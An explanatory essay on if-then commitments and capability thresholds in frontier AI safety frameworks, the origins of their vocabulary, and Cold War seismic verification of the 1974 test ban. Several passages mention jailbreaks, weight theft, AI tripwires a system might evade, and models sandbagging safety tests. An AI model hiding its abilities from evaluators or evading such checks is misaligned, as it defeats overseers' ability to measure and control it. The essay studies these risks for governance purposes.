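# Tripwires, thresholds and if-then commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks

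## What an if-then commitment is and what it assumes

An if-then commitment is a promise that an AI developer makes about dangerous capabilities its future models might have. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. His example is a model that could guide a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that guidance from it.

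Karnofsky wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and had helped develop the idea the year before. He also has a stake in if-then commitments because he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that make them, and went to work there full-time in January 2025.

If-then commitments cover frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection against theft. A developer sets out its commitments, evaluations and safeguards in a safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,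 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### The working parts

Every such promise needs a trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire capability and many companies call a capability threshold. In the weapons example, the trigger is the ability to advise a malicious person to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky fills in some of the blanks in footnotes. The person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, and offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference. (He sketched triggers for other risks that December, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire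 Capabilities for AI*.)

The developer then needs a test. Nobody could run the ideal experiment, which would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group who have only search engines and textbooks. Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Novices could attempt the hardest laboratory steps on something harmless, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people. A human expert could play the part of a future model and advise novices over a chat channel, which would reveal where expert help matters most and supply material for automated tests. The simplest option, and the usual method in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. This is much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one, because a model that does badly on easy questions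 is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may still be useless in a laboratory.

A poor result can also understate a model's ability, because the same model might do better with different prompts, further training or more tools. Evaluators therefore try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. Results can be too high when a model has memorised something close to the test.

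Since tests miss things and models improve between tests, developers can leave a safety margin, or buffer, and act when a model comes near the trigger. Under its first policy, Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and aim for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase. A model that had only just entered the buffer should then still fall short of the capability level that worried the company.

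The response in Karnofsky's example has two parts because people can get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests in two ways. Users can "jailbreak" the model with certain patterns of dialogue, and anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model, can remove the refusals. The developer must therefore deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. The commitment is also hard to meet for developers who publish their weights, since anyone could then remove the protections. He leaves open whether particular commitments make sense for such models, given how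 useful they are.

Finally, somebody has to check that the developer ran the tests properly and kept its commitments. In 2024 developers mostly did this themselves, with some provision for informing the board and hiring outside auditors. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, distinguishes three views of who should be in charge. Some people would leave commitments voluntary, some want governments to make companies write their own and keep them, and some want governments to write them. Transformer favours the second approach, arguing that competition will tempt companies to ignore voluntary promises and that too little is known to fix the details in law. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to be followed by industry standards and audits, and then by regulation. He thought developers should end up under stricter rules than they would choose.

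### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, now called METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked developers to specify limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability included a way for outsiders to verify compliance and a safeguard against rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

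Anthropic (2023) had put the first such policy into effect a week earlier, on 19 September. It covered only catastrophic risks, which the company defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

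Leading AI companies published their safety policies on 27 October 2023 at the request of the UK Technology Secretary, in time for the following week's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. UK officials released a guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the same day. They suggested tying thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. They also conceded that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably enough, and suggested setting lower "buffer thresholds" to keep developers from overshooting the actual ones.

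*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* on 20 May 2024) proposes that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. It recommends if-then commitments as a stopgap until regulation is complete. Companies should say which safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems, and should let independent people scrutinise these commitments. In the longer run, developers should carry the burden of proof by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

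The next day, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had made similar commitments. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to monitor how close its models came to those thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

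The wording is loose in two places. It uses "threshold" both for a level of danger that calls for safeguards and for a ceiling that the remaining risk must stay under once the safeguards are working. It also uses "deemed" without specifying who decides. In practice the companies decide, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

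In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the thresholds as "red lines", while Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany a voluntary pledge. At the end of the summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

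Four more companies later joined the sixteen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds.

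### Why promise on a condition

Much of the appeal of the form comes from a quarrel about timing. Some people expect dangerous abilities soon, others in decades or never, and Karnofsky's point is that all of them can accept the same conditional sentence. The worried expect it to bring safeguards before long. The doubters expect it to cost little more than some testing. METR had pitched the idea in the same way in 2023, to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, put the case to the doubters bluntly: if they are right, the policy will require no intervention, so they have nothing to be upset about. (Chris Painter is METR's policy director.)

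This bargain works only if the evaluations are accurate enough, as METR noted. A false alarm burdens the doubters with precautions against a danger that does not exist, and a missed warning leaves the worried without the protection they agreed to. METR acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Agreeing on a condition therefore postpones part of the dispute between the two camps until someone has to interpret a test result.

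Karnofsky's other reason is planning, which depends less on the accuracy of the test. A company that expects to reach the trigger in a given number of years can work backwards to the staff and security it needs now. Painter says company leaders tend to see the safety team as a nice extra until they realize that missing safeguards could one day delay the next model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that this pressure was one of the original goals, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had also hoped that regulators would learn from companies' trial and error which tests and safeguards are practical.

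He acknowledged several limits of if-then commitments. They suit a small number of discrete catastrophes that a developer can prevent, but are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents. They also require people to guess at risks in advance. And a careful company may stop while a careless one carries on, so METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

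### Four conditions for a reliable trigger

The "then" follows reliably from the "if" only when the trigger refers to a defined quantity, that quantity has a sharp boundary, the people who must act can see a model cross it, and they then carry out the response. Later sections test each of these four conditions.

A quantity is defined when two competent people, given the same evidence, would measure the same thing. Karnofsky's trigger comes close because it is essentially a probability of success, but that probability depends on who the novice is, which weapon is involved and how much damage counts. A change in any of these may determine whether the same model crosses the threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to set "measurable" risk tiers, but many thresholds are still stated only in words. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026),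 a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reviewers found that even the fuller recent frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

A boundary is sharp when models fall clearly on one side or the other, with few in between. Danger might jump once an ability passes some point, or it might rise smoothly. If it rises smoothly, a model that gives a novice a 9 percent chance of success is nearly as dangerous as one that gives 11 percent, and a line at 10 percent is somebody's choice. Chosen lines can work well. Police can enforce a speed limit, for example, without showing that the last mile per hour made the driver dangerous. But if a developer shelves an expensive model for being slightly over a chosen line, people may ask for proof that the small difference makes the model dangerous.

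Whether a crossing is visible depends on what people can find out. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors noted that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and concluded that any decision that relies on a model being below a red line needs a large safety margin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies acted without having seen a definite crossing. Anthropic (2026) later called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Even a result that persuades a company's own evaluators may not persuade its board, a regulator or a competitor.

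How sharp a threshold is and how visible it is are separate properties, and a threshold can have either one alone. Ice on a pond breaks at a definite load, but a person walking on it cannot see what that load is. Similarly, a model could gain an ability abruptly while its developer remained unaware of it until a user happened to try the right prompt.

By contrast, anyone with the records can tell whether a training run passed a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, but there is no reason to think a model becomes dangerous at that threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts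 praised such thresholds as easy to measure and open to outside checking. Others objected that developers can game them, and there was wide agreement that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine by itself whether a system is acceptable.

Hidden and blurred lines also call for different remedies. Better tests help a developer find a hidden line, but they don't make a blurred one sharper. A safety margin gives some protection against crossing a hidden line, provided there is a scale on which to measure the margin. When the line is blurred, a margin mostly leads people to have the same argument about a lower point.

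The last condition is that the response actually follows, which depends more on people and institutions than on measurement. The safeguards have to exist by the time the developer needs them. Someone must have the authority to stop a launch and be willing to use it while competitors keep going. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. A company with such a framework could measure its model perfectly and still have nobody responsible for stopping a launch.

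## Where the words come from

Calling a capability threshold a "tripwire" or a "red line" makes it sound definite, since people can usually tell whether somebody has walked into a tripwire. Soldiers and diplomats used both terms long before anyone applied them to AI. For most of the vocabulary, though, there is little evidence that AI developers took it from nuclear strategy. Two writers can easily pick the same word out of ordinary English, so a resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing unless whoever brought the word into AI policy named a source.

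### Tripwire

A literal tripwire is a cord, strung close to the ground, that sets off an alarm or a mine. By the 1950s American strategists were using the word for small forces stationed abroad whose job was to bring in a larger one. The best-known account of how such forces work is in *Arms and Influence* (1966) by the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked how the United States could persuade the Soviet Union that it would risk a major war over somewhere far away. A threat to fight for another country is harder to believe than a threat to defend one's own, because the country that made the threat may prefer to back down when the time comes.

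Schelling's example was West Berlin. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and its garrison of about 12,000 Allied troops, some 7,000 of them American, could not have held it against the Soviet army. Schelling described what the troops could do instead: "Bluntly, they can die." No American president could easily ignore the deaths of thousands of soldiers, so an attack on the garrison would force a larger response. Soviet leaders could foresee this, which gave them a reason not to attack, although political scientists still dispute how well such forces deter.

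In this arrangement an adversary decides whether to trigger the tripwire, and everyone can see when it does. The defender has deliberately given up some of its freedom to back down. It also wants everyone to know about the garrison, because a secret one would not deter an attack.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "tripwire" a technical meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014). His tripwires are one of several methods for limiting what an AI system can do, along with isolating it from the outside world and deliberately restricting its abilities. Developers run diagnostic tests on the system, and a mechanism shuts it down if the tests detect danger. The tests may be kept secret from the system, which helps them work. They might examine the system's behavior, abilities or internal workings. For instance, a developer could set up a fake internet connection and cut the power if the system tried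 to use it. Bostrom doubted that this would hold a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any tripwire that humans designed.

Karnofsky changed the meaning again by making the tripwire a capability of the model itself. Although his definition doesn't credit Schelling, Bostrom or anyone else, a link to Bostrom is plausible, since *Superintelligence* was widely read among people who worry about AI risk and its tripwires already included tests of ability.

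Karnofsky separates the tripwire from the test for whether a model has crossed it. He proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice, such as a harmless laboratory trial with amateurs. A model that did well might still lack the capability, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it, and act accordingly.

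Karnofsky also writes about "drawing" tripwires and about models "crossing" them, the way people talk about lines. An ordinary tripwire starts the response, whereas Karnofsky wants the safeguards to be ready by the time a model crosses his. His tripwire is therefore a deadline, so the developer needs an earlier signal to start work. Google calls such a signal an "alert threshold" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and sets it slightly below a critical capability level (CCL), its name for a capability threshold. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The alert threshold is therefore more like an ordinary tripwire than the CCL is.

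The larger change is that there is no longer an adversary. An AI developer chooses where to put the wire, trains the model that may cross it, runs the tests and pays for the response. It also wants a more capable model, which gives it a reason to move the wire. Schelling's analysis of Berlin offers little help here, and his later essays on self-command fit better. In one of them, a smoker destroys his cigarettes and swears never to smoke again, but three hours later he is out looking for an open shop. A developer may have the same trouble keeping its resolution and, unlike the smoker, may also be unsure whether it has broken it.

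The model itself could become an adversary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "sandbagging" among the capabilities that need more research. A sandbagging model performs differently in a safety test than it would under real conditions. If a model did this to hide what it could do, Bostrom's tripwires would again be the closer comparison, and his worry that the system might get around them would apply too.

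### Red line

"Red line" has several possible origins. Engineers mark the highest safe speed of an engine in red. In 1928 a group of oil companies agreed not to compete with one another inside a red line on a map of the former Ottoman Empire. In 1976 Israel and Syria reached an understanding, through American diplomats, about how far Syrian forces could go in Lebanon, and people called its limits red lines. Barack Obama used the phrase in August 2012 to warn Syria against using chemical weapons. A month later, Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations to show how far Iran could be allowed to enrich uranium toward a nuclear weapon.

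In diplomacy, a red line is a warning to another party about what it must not do, and the consequences are often left vague. In AI, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors, Beth Barnes of METR and campaigners for international limits have all used the phrase. The closest link between this usage and nuclear policy is a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024. They listed red lines for AI and recalled that cooperation among scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. They cited this as a precedent for working together, but did not say where the phrase came from.

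Journalists also apply "red line" to companies that do not use the term themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, wrote on a marketing trade site that Google had added new levels below its "red lines". Google's own term is "critical capability level", and it will release a model beyond that level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A reader could take "red line" to mean that Google had promised never to build or release such a model.

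(A search of Anthropic's policy page does turn up "redline", next to each recent version of the policy. The company means it in the lawyer's sense, a copy with the changes marked.)

### Threshold and breakout

The word "threshold" originally meant the sill of a door. Nineteenth-century psychologists used it for the weakest sound or light that a person can notice, and toxicologists use it for the dose below which a poison has no detectable effect. Strategists wrote of the "nuclear threshold", the point at which a war becomes nuclear, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. The word was already so widely used that AI developers had little need to take it from a particular source.

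The word "threshold" can also refer to a point in a gradual change. Psychologists found that people notice a very faint sound on some trials and miss it on others, and that the share of trials on which they notice it rises smoothly as the sound gets louder. By convention, many psychologists put the threshold where people notice the sound half the time. A convention like this works well when everyone uses the same scale and can repeat the test.

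OpenAI uses "threshold" for three things. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. An "indicative threshold" is a score on an automated test which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. An "efficacy threshold" concerns how well a safeguard performs. However exactly OpenAI defines the indicative threshold, an internal group of company leaders still uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold, considering the scores together with other evidence.

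Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) labels its column of triggers "Capability or usage threshold". One trigger covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. This trigger depends partly on how a model is used, so a model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable if its developer gave it more access.

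"Breakout" has the clearest roots in arms control. Negotiators used it for a sudden move beyond the limits of a treaty. In disputes over Iran, "breakout time" came to mean the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Writers on possible AI treaties use the word in the arms-control sense. Programmers use it in an unrelated sense, for software escaping the restricted environment it runs in. The word does not appear in the Anthropic, OpenAI or Google frameworks.

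Google sets its alert thresholds to allow for the possibility that a model will reach a critical capability level (CCL) before the next full assessment, and may test more often if progress speeds up. This is similar to the concern behind breakout time, which is what a state could finish between nuclear inspectors' visits. Analysts can estimate breakout time from the number and efficiency of a country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, but AI developers have no comparable formula. Anthropic dropped its sixfold compute buffer in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how much buffer it needed.

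### AI Safety Levels

When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, it said it had modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set out how laboratories should handle dangerous organisms. The levels run from 1 to 4. Level 1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and ordinary precautions such as washing hands are enough. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff work in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

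Anthropic's safety levels began in a similar way. Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered the large language models of the time, and level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic planned to define level 4 and above later.

One important difference was that Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both safeguards and models, whereas biosafety levels describe laboratories and working practices, and biologists sort the organisms themselves into separate "risk groups". In October 2024 Anthropic brought ASLs closer to the biosafety system by restricting the term to safeguards and introducing capability thresholds to determine when it would need stronger ones.

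Anthropic then started to abandon the ladder. It had committed to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025 because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The current policy no longer mentions biosafety and keeps ASLs only as names for the protections that existing models have. For future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", and it now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about risk.

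Like AI safety levels, the four biosafety levels are an administrative convention rather than a natural division. They work partly because a laboratory usually knows which organism it has and can look up how others have handled it safely. Anthropic, by contrast, was writing rules for models that did not exist yet. Its difficulties suggest that a company cannot specify the upper levels far in advance, though they don't prove that discrete levels can never work for AI.

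### Safety cases and defence in depth

The argument Anthropic now asks for resembles a safety case, a term borrowed explicitly from other hazardous industries. Britain built up its system for licensing nuclear sites after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and operators came to justify their plants with written safety cases. Regulators extended the method to other industries, including offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

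*Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists aviation and nuclear power among the industries where safety cases are already common. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also trace the history of safety cases to safety-critical industries. Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the rigour of aviation and nuclear power would be hard to match.

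Defence in depth began as a military idea, in which an army prepares several positions one behind another so that an attacker who breaks through the first still faces the next. Nuclear engineers apply it to reactors, where metal cladding around the fuel, a steel pressure vessel and a containment building stand between the radioactive material and the public. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommended the approach for AI and quoted the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The paper's main model, however, is cybersecurity, which had also adopted defence in depth.

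OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles and explains it as stacking measures "to create safety through redundancy". In November 2026, OpenAI used the phrase as a main heading in *Managing frontier AI risk*, for safeguards that run from research through to public release. Layered safeguards suit an unclear threshold better than a single tripwire does, because a developer that already has several safeguards in place depends less on knowing exactly when a model becomes dangerous.

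### The words in the frameworks

The table covers Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025) and Google's version 3.1 (April 2026).

| Term | Evidence of where it came from | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | Resembles deterrence; Karnofsky credits no source | No | No | No |
| Red line | Resembles diplomacy | No | No | No |
| Breakout | Arms control, when used of treaties | No | No | No |
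| Threshold | Ordinary word with many older uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Critical" as a level | No source given | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Safety Level | Documented: US biosafety levels | Yes, for existing protections | No | No |
| Safety case | Documented: safety engineering, including nuclear power | Only in the change log | No | Yes |
| Defence in depth | Documented: nuclear safety and cybersecurity | No | Yes, for security | Yes, for security |

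OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The table leaves out OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its duties under Californian and European law.

OpenAI's use of "critical" more likely comes from computer security than from nuclear physics, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its first framework graded risks as low, medium, high and critical, the same four words that computer-security teams use to grade software flaws. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they played no part in its work. "Critical" is also the term that most invites a nuclear reading, because a critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction, and Google similarly defines a CCL as the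 "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm. Neither company, however, connects the word with nuclear physics or nuclear weapons.

Google and OpenAI use the word "critical" differently. Google's critical level for weapons concerns help for people with low to medium resources. OpenAI classes help for novices with known biological or chemical threats as "High" and reserves "Critical" for more extreme abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

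All three frameworks do use one Cold War military term, "red-teaming", which means testing a system by attacking it. In American war games, the red team played the Soviet side. Computer-security teams adopted the term well before AI developers did.

AI safety frameworks mostly did not take their vocabulary from the nuclear field. The documented nuclear connections are with power station safety, and even those terms could equally have come from aviation or cybersecurity. The language of deterrence comes mainly from people who write about the frameworks. They may find "tripwire" vivid and useful, but a reader who takes it literally will expect an adversary and an unmistakable event, and an if-then commitment usually has neither.

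Engineering terms can also mislead. A reactor operator can base a safety case on known physics and long experience with similar plants. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability adds new complexity.

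## How sharp thresholds were in deterrence and arms control

Some older thresholds were as definite as the word "tripwire" suggests. Arms-control agreements set limits in kilotons, kilograms and percentages, and inspectors could compare a measurement with the limit. Other thresholds, such as the one between having a nuclear weapon and not having one, never had an agreed definition. Even a numerical limit could cause years of argument about whether a country had exceeded it, as with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

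### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, of more than 150 kilotons, over ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, both countries had carried out many larger tests in the 1960s. The limit stopped them from testing their most powerful warheads at full strength.

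The yield limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty was a political choice. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Russian recollection of the talks, describes how negotiators finished the text in about three weeks and printed it on treaty paper with a blank space for the limit. Soviet weapons officials wanted to allow some explosions much larger than the final limit, including one or two of over a megaton. Nixon and Brezhnev settled the number when they met in Moscow.

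The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did not mark a point where a bomb becomes a different kind of weapon. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the American analysts Evernden and Marsh (1987) judged that Soviet designers would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead, which made small breaches of the limit less worrying. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, advises against setting a threshold where tests slightly above it would be especially valuable, because small breaches are hard to prevent or prove.

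The kiloton originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but measurements of TNT's energy mostly ranged from 900 to 1,100 calories per gram, so American scientists defined the kiloton as 10¹² calories. Only energy the bomb releases promptly counts towards the yield, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted definition of "prompt". The two countries may therefore have calculated yields slightly differently. This was a minor problem compared with measuring the other side's explosions from thousands of kilometres away.

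### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. American analysts used the P wave, a compression wave that passes through the body of the Earth and arrives first. At each recording station they calculated a magnitude, *m*:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + B

Here A is the largest movement in the first few seconds of the wave, in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. They averaged the results from many stations and then converted magnitude into yield, using a line fitted to explosions whose yields they already knew. The general form is:

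m = a + b log₁₀ Y + bias correction

Y is the yield in kilotons. The US government classified the values of a and b that it used. Evernden and Marsh published their own line for large explosions at the Nevada test site, where no bias correction applies:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

(This is the same as m = 3.96 + 0.8 log₁₀ Y.)

The largest Soviet tests after the treaty, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, had a magnitude of about 6.2. The Nevada line would put their yield at about 630 kilotons (10 to the power of 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95), roughly four times the legal limit.

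The Nevada line is the wrong one for Kazakhstan. Nevada lies in a geologically young region, and the hot, possibly part-molten rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the wave strongly. An explosion there looks much bigger from a distance than the same explosion in Nevada. Analysts have to subtract the difference from the Soviet magnitude before they use the Nevada line, and the answer depends heavily on how much they subtract:

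| Bias subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | about 175 kilotons |

Each tenth of a unit of magnitude changes the estimated yield by a third. A bias of 0.5 would lower the estimate for the same test to exactly 150 kilotons.

According to Evernden and Marsh, the US government rejected the early evidence for a bias, then in 1977 adopted a correction of 0.2, although studies already indicated at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. They blamed this choice for the later accusations of Soviet cheating. Evernden had done some of the early research and so was partly defending his own work, but other evidence supported his view. Surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock, gave much lower yields for the same Soviet explosions. P-wave arrival times also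 supported it, since rock that slows P waves also weakens them.

Intelligence on Soviet missiles provided a check that didn't depend on seismology. The CIA estimated that several new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Assuming a bias of 0.2, seismic estimates put five large Soviet tests from before 1976 at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known purpose for a Soviet warhead. A bias of 0.35 lowered those estimates to 400 to 500 kilotons.

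### Accusations and allowances

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. It was suspicious partly because the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the signing, which suggested that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit at first and then exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment gave other possible reasons for the growth, including a decision to move larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union had invited American scientists to calibrate its test site. A country hiding violations would be unlikely to do this, because better calibration would reveal the size of past tests as well as future ones.

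About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number exceeded the limit. Some estimates above the limit are expected even when a country complies, because random error will put about half the measurements of tests conducted right at the limit above it. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues separately calculated, using a bias of 0.35, that the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 had yields of 140 to 161 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the overall pattern was consistent with compliance.

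Officials commonly described seismic estimates of yield as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95 times in 100. A Defense Department official told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible but very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of producing a reading of 150 or less. The chance of three such tests in a row all producing readings that low was roughly 1 in 64,000.

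These odds apply to random error, which a cheat cannot predict. A systematic error is more dangerous. If the Americans had subtracted too much for geology, every Soviet test would have looked smaller than it was, and Soviet planners who knew this could have exploited it. The remedy is to calibrate the site with explosions there whose yields are known from another method.

The treaty's protocol provided for an exchange of geological data and calibration results, but only once both countries had ratified it. The Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, which also delayed the exchange of data that might have helped. In 1974 American officials had accepted measurements accurate to within a factor of two, but by 1988 they wanted a factor of 1.3. Many people suspected they had picked this figure because it was the claimed accuracy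 of a new American measuring system.

Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the negotiators also allowed for honest mistakes. The Soviet side raised the idea of an understanding about them in the spring of 1974. In the text FAS reproduces, the two countries agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about a breach, and the United States said it would check that breaches were not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

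The Office of Technology Assessment compared this with enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't ticket a driver clocked at 58.7, because neither the speedometer nor the radar is that accurate, but they do ticket a driver clocked at 65. Similarly, a reading of 160 kilotons would not prove a violation, but a reading of 180 to 190 would suggest a likely one. The real limit was still not 180, because a test of that size could just as easily have produced a reading well over 200.

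The two governments settled the argument over measurement with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method, called CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shorts the cable as it spreads, so the remaining length shows how fast the shock is moving, and a bigger explosion produces a faster shock. An error of one metre in the distance to the bomb shifts the estimate of the explosion's size by about 50 kilotons.

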